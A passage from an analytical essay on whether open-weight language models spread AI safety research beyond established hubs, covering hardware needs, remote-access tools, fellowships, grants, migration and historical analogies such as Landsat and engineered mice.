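The first term grows as the reconstruction gets worse. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in $f$, which pushes most of them to zero during training, and $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts. Ideally, each remaining entry matches something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical pattern. Training the program requires activations from a very large amount of text, and only someone with the model's weights can produce them.

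Anthropic published influential results with this method in 2023, and Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a flurry of follow-up work. Llama Scope was part of that work. Its first and last authors, Zhengfu He and Xipeng Qiu, were at Fudan University in Shanghai, so it was not a branch of an American project. They also released their trained autoencoders, so other groups did not have to train their own. But their research question came from Anthropic in San Francisco. Shanghai also has a state-backed AI laboratory and several other safety groups, so Fudan is better evidence of a Chinese hub than of research spreading to places without one.

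Peking University's Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab made a similar move. As its name suggests, the lab had a background in images. It joined Concordia AI's list in 2024, after finding that it could read a language model's representations of people's beliefs from the model's activations. The lab needed an open model to read those activations, but it already had staff, students and university support.

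The Gulf has a longer history in this field than most accounts mention. Sajjad, Fahim Dalvi and Nadir Durrani worked at the Qatar Computing Research Institute in Doha when they began to study neural translation models with Belinkov and James Glass of MIT, around 2017. In 2019 Dalvi was first author of a paper on how to find individual neurons that had learned a particular concept. The group led papers and kept publishing, far from any hub, before the first strong open chat model was released. By 2026 Sajjad listed addresses at New York University Abu Dhabi and at Dalhousie University in Canada. Doha would have been a good candidate for a new centre in 2019. Free access to a model was only part of the reason, and a research institute with permanent staff and a partnership with MIT surely mattered as well.

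Newer activity is harder to judge. Michal Štefánik, a researcher at Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), is the lead organiser of the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026). The team also includes Qianying Liu, from the NII's research centre for large language models; Philipp Mondorf, a core organiser and doctoral student in Munich; and a member who divides their time between the NII and University College London. People outside the hubs are leading this project, rather than contributing remotely to someone else's paper. A single event can't show that the NII trains successors or will keep publishing in the area, though a few years of papers with first and last authors in Tokyo would.

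The Latin American example is Iván Arcuschin Moreno, who trained in computer science at the University of Buenos Aires and proposed the third workshop on mechanistic interpretability with Andrew Lee. Organising a workshop gives him real influence over what the field discusses, but one organiser doesn't make Buenos Aires a centre. The test is whether students there go on to publish from Argentina. Africa and India have no equivalent among the authors and organisers named here. Groups may well exist that appear on neither list, since the same networks tend to supply both authors and organisers.

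### Robustness

Robustness research started from a wider geographic base, as Toner and Acharya's clusters show. Many of its leading groups had worked on image models before language models, so they already knew how to search for inputs that break a model and how to measure whether a defence works. When open chat models arrived, these groups could test them without first building a new field.

Tsinghua's Statistical AI and Learning Group in Beijing, a typical case, had worked on adversarial images for years. According to Concordia AI, by spring 2024 the group had worked with researchers from the company RealAI to test how well Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V withstood altered images, and had also studied the weaknesses of systems made up of several AI agents. Both Bard and GPT-4V were closed, so an established robustness group could do prominent work on language models without their weights,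 even though open models make many experiments easier.

In the same survey, Concordia AI checked whether the people guiding each Chinese safety group's work had been among the most-cited 2% of scientists in their fields, on a list compiled at Stanford with data up to the end of 2022. Seven of the 11 key groups had at least one such person, and six had someone who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference. Concordia AI used these honours to predict that the groups would do good work. Because scientists with such records were prominent before they turned to frontier models, the honours also suggest that the early growth in Chinese safety research came largely from established researchers changing subject.

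The University of Tübingen in Germany was a leading place for research on why image models fail. Sharkey and colleagues cite two 2019 papers with Tübingen authors to show how differently people and machines solve problems. The papers found that models often recognise an elephant by its skin rather than its shape, and that they can identify a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it. Such models work well until the background or texture changes. The 2026 interpretability review has an author from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which also has a site in Tübingen. Tübingen had the people and the reputation before open language models existed, so newer work there should not be counted as research spreading to a new place.

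Singapore stands out for how much research it produces for its size. It had 112 papers at Stanford HAI's six conferences in 2025, more than the UK. The study of safety-critical layers described earlier also came from Singapore, and it is one of the best examples in CSET's sample of safety research that requires model weights. That study is as much about interpretability as robustness.

It is less clear whether Singapore is a new centre or an old one with a new subject. Toner and Acharya grouped it with the rest of the world, so their baseline can't show how much robustness research it produced before 2021. Nanyang Technological University was already rising in language-model research generally. The count of 112 papers also gives Singapore full credit for any that its researchers wrote with colleagues in China or elsewhere. To settle the matter, someone would have to check what the Singapore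 researchers who now publish on the robustness of open models were working on in 2020, and how many of their former students have started their own groups.

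## What researchers need besides the weights

The groups in Haifa, Shanghai, Boston and Doha had processors, salaries, supervisors and students as well as free models. If those are harder to get than weights, open releases mainly help people who already have everything else. Computing power is the easiest of these needs to measure.

### How much hardware a model takes

To run a model at a useful speed, a researcher has to fit its weights into the memory of one or more graphics processors (GPUs). With $P$ billion parameters at $b$ bytes each, the weights take $bP$ gigabytes. If each GPU has $M$ gigabytes of memory, the smallest number of GPUs that can hold the model is

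$$n = \left\lceil \frac{bP}{M} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Two bytes per parameter is a common format, and data-centre GPUs often have 80 GB.

| Parameters | Weights at two bytes each | 80 GB GPUs to hold them | Weights at half a byte each | Memory for full fine-tuning | 80 GB GPUs for full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 | 4 GB | 128 GB | 2 |
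| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 35 GB | 1,120 GB | 14 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 | 203 GB | 6,480 GB | 81 |

Researchers need more GPU memory than the weights alone take up, because the GPUs must also hold the activations and the text being processed. Storing each parameter in half a byte lets a 70-billion-parameter model run on one GPU, but the rounding changes the weights slightly, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to study the original weights.

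Full fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes per parameter with the standard method. Two bytes hold the weight and two hold its gradient. The other twelve hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that guide the updates. Few university groups have 81 GPUs to spare, but there is a popular shortcut, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a table of weights $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the model uses

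$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training, so the number of trained values falls from $dk$ to $r(d+k)$. If $d$ and $k$ are both 4,096 and $r$ is 16, that means 131,072 values instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. A researcher can fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model this way on a single GPU.

Many of the largest open models use only a fraction of their weights for each word. This saves time but not much memory, because the next word may need different ones. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights, most of them stored at one byte each, so loading it still takes about nine 80 GB GPUs.

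Researchers can rent this hardware instead of buying it. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, renting one 80 GB cloud GPU continuously for 30 days costs $1,440, and renting eleven costs $15,840. Most experiments need far less than a month of continuous use. A small grant could cover the first sum, though it may be more than a junior lecturer earns in a poorer country. Most people without a funder couldn't afford the second.

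Studying the largest models takes engineering skill as well as money. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NNsight and NDIF* that laboratories with high-end GPUs can study models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but that anything bigger is much harder. The researcher has to split the model across several machines and adapt the experiment to the split. A group with a good engineer can manage that, but a doctoral student working alone will probably choose a smaller model.

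### The models people study

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also checked which models interpretability researchers were using. They recorded the largest open-weight model in each of 184 papers from a 2024 survey of the field. They compared the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%. Among the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%. Only a small group of papers studied models that scored 70% or more.

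Better open models were available by then, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure were holding researchers back. They had built a service to solve that problem, so they had some stake in this explanation. Researchers also have other good reasons to choose a small model: it runs quickly, allows comparison with earlier results, and may be simple enough to understand internally. The survey also doesn't compare countries. If researchers in Berkeley were also studying small models, lack of hardware was holding back the whole field and can't explain why so much of it was in Berkeley.

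The 40% MMLU threshold is out of date. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, released in July 2024, scores above 60% and fits on one GPU, so a new survey would probably find far fewer papers below the threshold, even if nobody had acquired more hardware. It is now more useful to compare the models researchers use with the best open model available at the time, and by that measure researchers with one GPU may be as far behind as ever.

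Scientists in other fields have fallen behind in the same way. Trišović and colleagues studied half a million papers and found that most models adopted in science were open. In 2015 the average model scientists adopted was 5.4 times larger than the average new model, but by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average adopted one. Nearly three-quarters of the models adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, compared with just over a quarter of the models built that year.

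Trišović and colleagues think cost and technical difficulty are a plausible explanation for the size gap, but it also partly reflects suitability and habit. Image models made up nearly half of all use in 2024, and a biologist who wants to count cells may have no reason to use anything bigger. Scientists also tend to stay with established models, typically ones released at least three years before the paper that uses them.

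Papers that use small models may still get less recognition. Since 2020, papers that used a model ten times larger have tended to appear in journals with an impact factor 0.9 points higher and to receive about 1.2 times the citations, after allowing for year and field. (A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations its recent articles receive in a year.) Trišović and colleagues call this suggestive. That seems right, because well-funded groups can afford larger models and would probably be cited more anyway. The pattern fits Krueger's observation that some researchers feel work done without access to leading models is less relevant. The differences are modest, though, and model size explains only a small part of the variation between papers.

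Open models have a clear advantage when researchers want to modify a model. Scientists fine-tuned or otherwise customised the model in 40% of the cases in which they adopted an open one, compared with 18% for closed models. The open models they customised were mostly small enough for them to handle.

### Which countries have the computing power

Most of the hardware for the largest models is in the US. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts the US share of electrical capacity in data centres built mainly for AI at 67% in 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compares the performance of large AI computing clusters. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses customs records and production data to estimate where chips have ended up.

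| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of AI data centres, 2024 | 67% | – |
| Performance of AI supercomputers, March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| AI computing power installed since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Planned power capacity of AI data centres, 2030 | 73% | 5% |

(A dash means that no figure is given here.)

Different methods give similar estimates of the American share, but China's share is less certain because the 2030 figure relies on plans that companies have made public, and Chinese companies may disclose less. Epoch AI also estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. Even so, on current plans, the ten largest national markets would have 93% of AI data-centre power in 2030, leaving only 7% for the rest of the world.

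Simple counts of facilities give a much more even picture. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first attempt to map where cloud companies keep the GPUs they rent to the public. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on an Oxford study, which Lehdonvirta also worked on, that found 132 cloud company sites with AI capabilities, including 26 in the US, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. Each site counts once, however many GPUs it has, so the count measures reach rather than concentration. Even on this generous measure, Brazil was the only country in South America with public AI computing, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

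Public supercomputers are closer to what many academics use. According to *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025), the number of countries with machines in the Top500, a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers, rose sharply until the mid-2010s and has settled at 56. But the top 5% of countries held 65% of the list's capacity in 2023, up from 58% in 1993.

A researcher in Nairobi can rent a GPU in Virginia, so these shares don't measure the hardware available to researchers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that a machine's location doesn't determine who can use it, since many are available through the cloud. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of these companies sell access to anyone who can pay.

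An interpretability project on an 8-billion-parameter model may need only one H100, an 80 GB Nvidia GPU. That is a minute fraction of global capacity, which Stanford HAI puts at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. National capacity matters more for research on the largest models, and in places where researchers can't pay a foreign cloud company or can't send it sensitive data, and so depend on what their own university or government provides.

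### Borrowing hardware and reusing tools

The service that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built is called the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). It keeps large open models loaded on shared GPUs and lets researchers run experiments on the models' internals over the internet. Researchers write the experiments with a companion program, NNsight. An experiment goes through these steps:

1. On a laptop, the researcher writes code that picks out places inside the model and specifies what to read or change there.
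2. NNsight records these instructions as a graph, a map of which calculation feeds into which, without running the model.
3. It sends the graph to NDIF as a small file.
4. NDIF runs the model and carries out the researcher's instructions at the chosen places. If the model is too big for one machine, each machine receives the whole graph and handles its own part of the weights.
5. NDIF sends back only the results that the researcher asked to save.

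In one example, a researcher sets three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to a high value and asks the model to continue "The truth is the". The model then produces "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention takes three lines of code. The same code works on Llama 3.1 405B, so a researcher with a laptop can study a model whose weights would otherwise need eleven GPUs.

Sharing a loaded model saves a good deal of money. On an ordinary university cluster, every researcher reserves machines, loads a separate copy of the model and does the engineering to run it. With NDIF, many people can use one copy at once. An earlier system, Petals, spreads a model over volunteers' GPUs, but it has to send activations back and forth across the internet whenever a user changes them, which slows the work.

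NDIF removes most of the hardware problem for the models it hosts, but it makes researchers partly dependent on a provider again. They can't choose which models it loads, and they lose access if its funding runs out.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues present the design as a technical standard for what policy researchers call structured access, in which outsiders can examine a model's internals through an interface without receiving the weights. A closed developer could in principle offer the same access, which complicates the case for open weights. A researcher in Lima might find remote access to a closed model's activations more useful than a free copy of a model too large to run. But with open weights, a third party such as NDIF can set up the service without the developer's cooperation.

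Published tools also save money by sparing researchers from training their own. Training a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations down into more recognisable features, requires activations from an enormous amount of text. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 activations per token. At two bytes per activation, a billion tokens produce about 8.2 terabytes of data per layer, and the model has 32 layers. Researchers can avoid storing all this data by training the autoencoder as the model generates activations, but they still have to run the model over all the text.

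With Llama Scope, the Fudan team did this once and gave away the results. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides similar autoencoders for Gemma 2 models. A student can download one of these, run the matching model on one GPU and start looking at features the same day. The drawback is that newcomers are drawn to the few models that already have tools, so people at Google DeepMind and Fudan influence what researchers elsewhere study.

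In principle, anyone with a decent internet connection who can write Python, the programming language these tools use, can use them. User figures by country would be the best evidence of whether many people outside the established centres do. The list of people who built NDIF doesn't help much. Most of the 20 authors listed were at Northeastern University in Boston, and two gave addresses at universities in Clausthal and Hamburg. Download totals wouldn't be enough either, because they don't show what people went on to do.

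### Mentors and training

Researchers who study small and medium-sized models can afford or borrow the hardware they need. They also have to learn which questions are worth asking, how to tell a real finding from an artefact, and how to write a paper that reviewers will take seriously. Most researchers learn this from someone more experienced, and in AI safety those people mostly work in the hubs.

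The MATS fellowship is the best-known way to reach mentors. It lists mentors from organizations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and METR. Its summer 2026 fellows received a $15,000 stipend, housing, meals, travel, a research manager and $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks. For the winter 2027 cohort, based mainly in Berkeley and London, MATS raised the computing budget to as much as $16,000 a month for technical fellows. At a hypothetical price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would keep eleven 80 GB GPUs running all month, just enough to hold a 405-billion-parameter model. MATS therefore gives fellows who move to Berkeley both a mentor and hardware, which researchers who stay at home have to find separately.

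Remote programmes reach many more countries. The largest is the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), in which experienced researchers supervise three-month, part-time projects. Kairos, the non-profit that runs it, reports that 309 people in 55 countries worked on 80 projects in autumn 2025. No other figure on training or funding in this field covers as many countries. In spring 2026 SPAR offered more than 130 projects and didn't require research experience.

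A SPAR participant usually works on a mentor's project, so a resulting paper may extend the field's geographic reach without creating a research group in the participant's country. The work still gives the participant a publication, a reference and some idea of how research is done, which are hard to get from a downloaded model.

Local groups could turn such individuals into a community. Kairos also runs the Pathfinder Fellowship, which gives money and mentoring to organisers of student AI safety groups. In autumn 2025 it supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries. Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* quotes organisers at the universities of Turin and Chicago and at Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil. One believed their group wouldn't exist without the programme. A programme naturally quotes its happiest participants, but the claim is believable because a little money and advice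 can easily decide whether a student society survives.

A student group can interest undergraduates in AI safety and help them apply for fellowships, but unlike a research group, it usually has no staff, no doctoral students and no reason to stay active once its founders graduate. Whether it strengthens research in its own country depends on what its members do next.

### Where fellows work afterwards

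Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. Clay estimates around 80% of the alumni still work in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. MATS reports the same percentage for its own alumni.

The figure is rough. Clay used AI tools to extract data from LinkedIn profiles, judged by eye whether each person's job counted as AI safety, and calls the result directional. People who left the field may also be less likely to mention an old safety fellowship on LinkedIn, so they would be missing from the sample. Several readers were surprised that the percentage was so high.

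The bigger problem for a study of geography is that Clay reports what kind of organisation the alumni work for, but not where they live. An 80% retention rate doesn't show how many foreign fellows stayed in California and how many went home. LinkedIn profiles normally show a location and a work history, so someone could probably use the data Clay has already collected to record each person's country before the fellowship and two years after it.

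Clay also found that thirteen fellows had gone directly between SPAR and MATS, the joint highest number for any pair of programmes. Since SPAR accepts beginners and MATS is very competitive, most of them presumably did SPAR first, so a remote programme was a step towards one based in Berkeley and London. Thirteen is only 6% of the 218 MATS fellows in the sample, but the true number could be higher because people tend to leave junior programmes off their profiles.

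According to MATS, about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. The first on its list, Apollo Research, is in London, where people already do this work, so it doesn't widen the field's geographic base. To show whether any of the start-ups took the work somewhere new, MATS would have to publish where each one is based and where its founders lived before.

Together, these facts suggest but don't establish that successful entrants are more likely to move to hubs than to build groups at home. They also provide little evidence about people who never join a fellowship. For example, none of this data would include someone who completes a doctorate in Seoul and becomes a lecturer in Busan, using open models throughout.

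### Who receives the grants

Researchers who want to stay in their home country need funding there. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, is the largest recent test of whether funders will provide it. It opened in July 2025 with money from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, bringing the total to £27 million.

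The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, at an average of roughly £450,000 each. The 60 projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

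The named recipients are mostly at prominent institutions in rich countries. The institute's examples are Bengio's LawZero, two economists at Yale and MIT, and two researchers at Stanford. Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, announced that two of its fellows were among four Canadian researchers with funded projects. Another grant went to economists at the Toulouse School of Economics and Northwestern University, near Chicago (TSE, *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!*, 2026). Few of these places are in the Bay Area or London, so the fund did pay for research outside the two main hubs, though largely by backing people who already had senior positions.

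Going from 42 countries to eight looks harsh, but chance and small numbers could account for much of it. About 7.5% of applications succeeded. If every application had that same chance, a country that submitted $n$ of them would win at least one grant with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.075)^n$$

The chance of at least one win is 32% for a country with five applications and 54% for one with ten. Many countries with only a few applicants would therefore have received nothing even if the winners had been chosen at random. The number of applications from each country would show whether those outside the eight did worse than chance. It would take more work to find out whether the cause was weak proposals or reviewers' unfamiliarity with where the applicants were based.

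The fund's payment schedule probably did discourage newcomers. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* states that the institute pays grants monthly in arrears, after recipients have reported on their milestones, and considers a single advance payment only in exceptional cases. A university can cover salaries for a month or two while it waits, but a new non-profit in Kampala with no savings may not be able to. However, companies and non-profits could apply as well as universities, and the fund offered cloud computing credits to people who lacked hardware.

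The Alignment Project is also an imperfect test for research on open models, because it funded work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science, much of which doesn't need model weights. But theorists need little equipment, so if grants for theory also go to a handful of countries, access to hardware can't fully explain why.

The table puts the Alignment Project beside the two Kairos programmes.

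| What people did | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Joined a SPAR project, autumn 2025 | 309 people | 55 |
| Applied to the Alignment Project | more than 800 applications | 42 |
| Received Pathfinder support, autumn 2025 | 65 organisers | 11 |
| Received an Alignment Project grant | 60 projects | 8 |

The programmes have different rules, and a group of 60 tends to cover fewer countries than a group of 309. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if interest and basic access were now widespread but money and institutional support were not. A researcher in one of the other 47 or so countries with SPAR participants can download a model, find a mentor and finish a project, but may have no obvious way to turn that work into a job in that country.

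When the UK government announced the grants in February 2026, it promised a second round that summer. The UK AI Security Institute has since written on the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. One large round can start a project, but a university deciding whether to create a permanent post will want some assurance of more money.

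### Leaving, and what the home country gets

ITPro's report on the Oxford study mentions a brain drain, in which talented developers leave poorer countries to work elsewhere. The worry is reasonable, but economists who study migration have long argued that a country can gain from people leaving. Some of their reasons apply to AI safety more than others.

The prospect of going abroad can persuade more people to train. Let $N_0$ be the number of people in a country who would learn interpretability if they had no chance of a job abroad, and $N_1$ the larger number who learn it when they do. If a share $m$ of them leaves, the country still ends up with more trained people as long as

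$$m < 1 - \frac{N_0}{N_1}$$

Suppose ten people in a country would have trained anyway, and fellowships in Berkeley raise the number to 25. The country gains unless more than 60% of them leave. Such a gain seems quite plausible for a subject that hardly anyone would study without the hope of a fellowship. But the formula counts everyone equally, and fellowships deliberately select the strongest people. A country could keep 13 of its 25 trainees and still lose everyone who was ready to lead a group.

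People who leave can also help from a distance by supervising students at their old university, recommending them for jobs and explaining how a foreign funder thinks. The Doha group's long partnership with MIT shows how much such ties can support, though that partnership linked two established institutions. A junior employee at a company in San Francisco can offer less help, especially if the company restricts what staff may discuss or publish.

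Time abroad brings the most benefit when people return. Belinkov, for example, took what he had learned at MIT to Haifa, and someone who had stayed in Haifa might have had less to offer. A new centre could gain more from researchers who spend a few years in Boston or Berkeley and then return than from those who never leave, so figures on where fellows live one year after a fellowship may be too early to show the benefit.

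If a researcher from Peru does better work in London, and that work makes AI systems less dangerous, people in Peru also benefit. This is a good reason for an individual to move and a fair defence of the fellowships. But it is irrelevant to whether the geographic base has widened, and a funder who fully accepted this argument would have little reason to pay for research in Lima.

People are probably more likely to return if they have a job to go back to. Belinkov could go to Haifa because the Technion had a position for him. A fellow from Peru with an offer from a London laboratory has to find someone at home to pay for similar work, which in most countries would mean persuading a university to create the post.

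## Whether open weights caused the change

More safety papers would probably have come from outside the hubs after 2023 even if no developer had released weights. Anyone who credits open weights with changing who publishes therefore has to estimate what would have happened without them.

### Other explanations

The general growth of AI research in China and India is the largest rival explanation. A department in Hyderabad that doubles its AI staff will probably publish more safety papers whichever models it uses. Such growth doesn't necessarily bring outsiders closer to the companies. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), which covers AI preprints from 2021 to early 2025, found a deepening divide between institutions as the field expanded, with universities and companies collaborating less than expected.

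Safety funding grew too, and funding affects which models people use. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) found that publicly funded research was more likely to use open-weight models. Projects with hardware or supercomputer time also tended to use open models, while those with cloud credits from industry tended to use closed models through an API. If a government buys GPUs for a university and its researchers then publish work on Qwen, they needed both the hardware and the weights, but in a simple before-and-after comparison their work would look like an effect of the weights alone.

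Some newcomers may only appear to be new, because databases such as ETO's sometimes fill in countries that older records lacked. Remote collaboration does add new researchers, but it can add them through projects that only prompt a closed model.

Language models have also made papers easier to write, which may help researchers whose first language isn't English. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) followed 168,553 authors from 2022 to mid-2024 and used a text detector to work out when each began writing with AI. On the preprint server that most AI researchers use, authors posted 36.2% more papers after they started, relative to those who hadn't. For authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, the increase was 37.7%. Because these figures are so close, writing help probably did little to change the regional balance in AI, unless far more people in Asia took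 it up. In biology, the corresponding figures were 52.9% and 89.3%.

Running AI models also got cheaper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Lower prices, rather than open weights, may explain why someone in Lima took up AI research in 2024.

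### Using prompt-only research as a comparison

Most of these forces affect safety research whether or not it needs weights. Papers that only prompt a model can therefore give some idea of how much would have changed anyway. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Here is an invented example:

| Type of safety paper | Led from outside the hubs, before | Led from outside the hubs, after | Change |
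|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-dependent | 30% | 38% | 8 points |
| Prompt-only | 32% | 37% | 5 points |

The estimated effect of open weights is the difference between the two changes:

$$(38 - 30) - (37 - 32) = 3 \text{ percentage points}$$

Looking only at weight-dependent papers would attribute all 8 points to open weights. Comparing the two types only in the later period would suggest an effect of 1 point, because it would ignore that weight-dependent papers started lower. If there were 1,000 weight-dependent papers in the later period, an effect of 3 points would mean that about 30 more of them had leaders outside the hubs than otherwise would have.

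An effect this small is hard to tell from chance. If each of the four shares $p_j$ comes from $n$ papers, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{n}}$$

With 400 papers behind each share, the standard error is 4.7 points, so an estimate of 3 points has a 95% interval from about −6 to +12. Roughly 3,800 papers per share would be needed for that interval to exclude zero. Miller and colleagues' sample, drawn from all of science, had only 242 papers. A serious study would need software to classify thousands of safety papers and would have to account for the software's errors.

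### Why the comparison could mislead

The method assumes that, without open releases, both shares would have changed by the same number of points. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers normally check whether the two shares moved together in earlier years. Here there is little earlier trend to check, because people wrote few prompt-only safety papers before ChatGPT.

A more awkward problem is that the same people often do both kinds of work. Take the invented example again, with 1,000 papers of each type in the later period. Suppose 20 of the weight-dependent papers came from groups outside the hubs that would have written prompt-only papers if they'd had no weights. Without that switch, the outside share would have been 360 out of 980 weight-dependent papers (36.7%) and 390 out of 1,020 prompt-only papers (38.2%), and the estimated effect would have been half a point instead of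 3 points. The switch could therefore produce most of the estimated effect without those groups publishing any more safety papers.

The method can also understate the effect, because a group drawn into safety research by an open model may later write prompt-only papers too, which raises the comparison share.

Access to AI also changed suddenly for prompt-only research. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) treats the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a sudden, largely unexpected expansion of access to AI across all fields. Meta's first LLaMA model followed three months later, so annual publication data can't separate their effects. Closed models have since spread to new places too. *Open Science, Closed Models* reports that in the Global South the share of AI-using papers that relied only on APIs rose from 0.4% to 10.0%, the highest of any group. If APIs widened the geographic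 base of prompt-only research, subtracting its growth could hide an effect of open weights.

The "before" period has no clear end. Researchers were studying BERT and GPT-2 years before LLaMA, so a period ending with LLaMA's release includes many who already had weights, which would tend to shrink the estimate. For others, a later release of Qwen may have mattered more than LLaMA, judging by Dunivin's results. Estimating the change year by year around several releases would be better than choosing one starting date.

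### Mice

Three older changes in access are easier to study, because each affected some research but not similar research. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mice. Cre-lox mice let researchers switch a gene on or off in a chosen tissue, and oncomice carried genes that cause cancer. Academics who wanted to share the mice had to sign a licence, pay a fee, report their progress to DuPont every year and give it rights over any resulting commercial products. DuPont lifted most of these restrictions for Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and for oncomice in July 1999, under agreements with the US National Institutes of Health and the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse repository.

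*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) compared citations to the papers that introduced 212 of these mice with citations to papers on about 2,400 mice that the agreements didn't cover. It controlled for each paper's age, the calendar year and the paper's usual citation rate. Citations to the affected papers rose by 24%. They rose by 32% for Cre-lox mice but only 21% for oncomice, which the Jackson Laboratory had already been distributing in defiance of DuPont's terms.

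Newcomers accounted for much of the increase. Citations rose by 28% among researchers who had never cited the mouse as last authors, and by 11% among those who had. These newcomers were probably leading the research, since they were last authors. Citations rose by 22.5% at institutions new to the mouse and by 16.3% at the others, a narrower gap, so many of the new researchers must have worked at places where somebody was already using the mouse.

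Later estimates are similar. Aghion's lecture slides, *Économie de la science* (2016), give increases of 38% for new last authors and 13.5% for old ones, though the second is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The team also checked whether citations to the affected papers had already been growing faster before the agreements, and found no sign of it. When they allowed for such a trend, though, the immediate jump for new last authors was no longer statistically significant, leaving only faster growth afterwards, of about 5% a year. The journal version, *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), also found that openness didn't reduce the number of new engineered mice.

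This is good evidence that easier access brings new people into a line of research. It is much weaker evidence about geography, because "new" here means that a researcher had not used a particular mouse before, which could be true of a professor at Harvard.

### Satellite images

The study of Landsat, a series of American satellites that photograph the Earth, comes closer to the geographic question. A private operator took over Landsat's images in 1985, charged $4,400 each and banned sharing. In 1995 the US government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A typical study needed about six images, which still cost $15,000 to buy, so free sharing may well have mattered more than the price cut.

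Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, collected about 24,000 publications that used or mentioned Landsat. They divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across. By 1985, clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with far fewer good images than others, so cheaper access should have made less difference to research on those blocks. After 1995, the number of papers about well-photographed blocks roughly tripled relative to the number about the others.

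The effect remained when Nagaraj and colleagues excluded blocks in China, and when they separately compared Landsat papers with more than 50,000 other papers in earth and environmental science. They were checking whether growth in China explained the effect, as it might explain the growth of safety research.

The study also mapped where authors were based. Many places in South America, Africa, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and China produced their first Landsat paper only after access improved. Output grew more at universities ranked 50th to 200th in the world than at the top 50, and more in poorer countries than in rich ones. But when a paper had authors in several countries, Nagaraj and colleagues assigned it to the income group of the poorest country, so a paper by five Americans and one Kenyan would count towards the growth outside rich countries. The result therefore measures how widely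 participation spread and is weak evidence of who led the work.

However, newcomers also studied new places instead of only joining existing projects. Papers with no earlier Landsat user among their authors introduced 3,982 new study locations, compared with 1,965 for papers with at least one. For new locations outside the US, authors worked an average of 3,196 km away, while Nagaraj and colleagues estimate that established users would have been 5,799 km away. They class their estimates of how study locations spread as descriptive, not causal, but the distances suggest that many newcomers were studying their own part of the world.

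### An early computer network

Bitnet, a forerunner of the internet, let American academics exchange email and files from 1981. Three universities had joined by the end of that year, 66 by 1984 and 225 by 1990. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) used the different joining dates to study collaboration between 270 universities on papers in seven electrical engineering journals.

Once both universities in a pair had connected to Bitnet, they became about 40% more likely to publish together in a given year, though the average pair started out doing so in only about one year in 750. Connecting just one university made no difference, and collaboration didn't rise before the connection, both of which make it more likely that Bitnet was responsible. Still, Agrawal and Goldfarb say only that the network "facilitated" collaboration, because universities chose when to join and may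 have done so for reasons related to their research.

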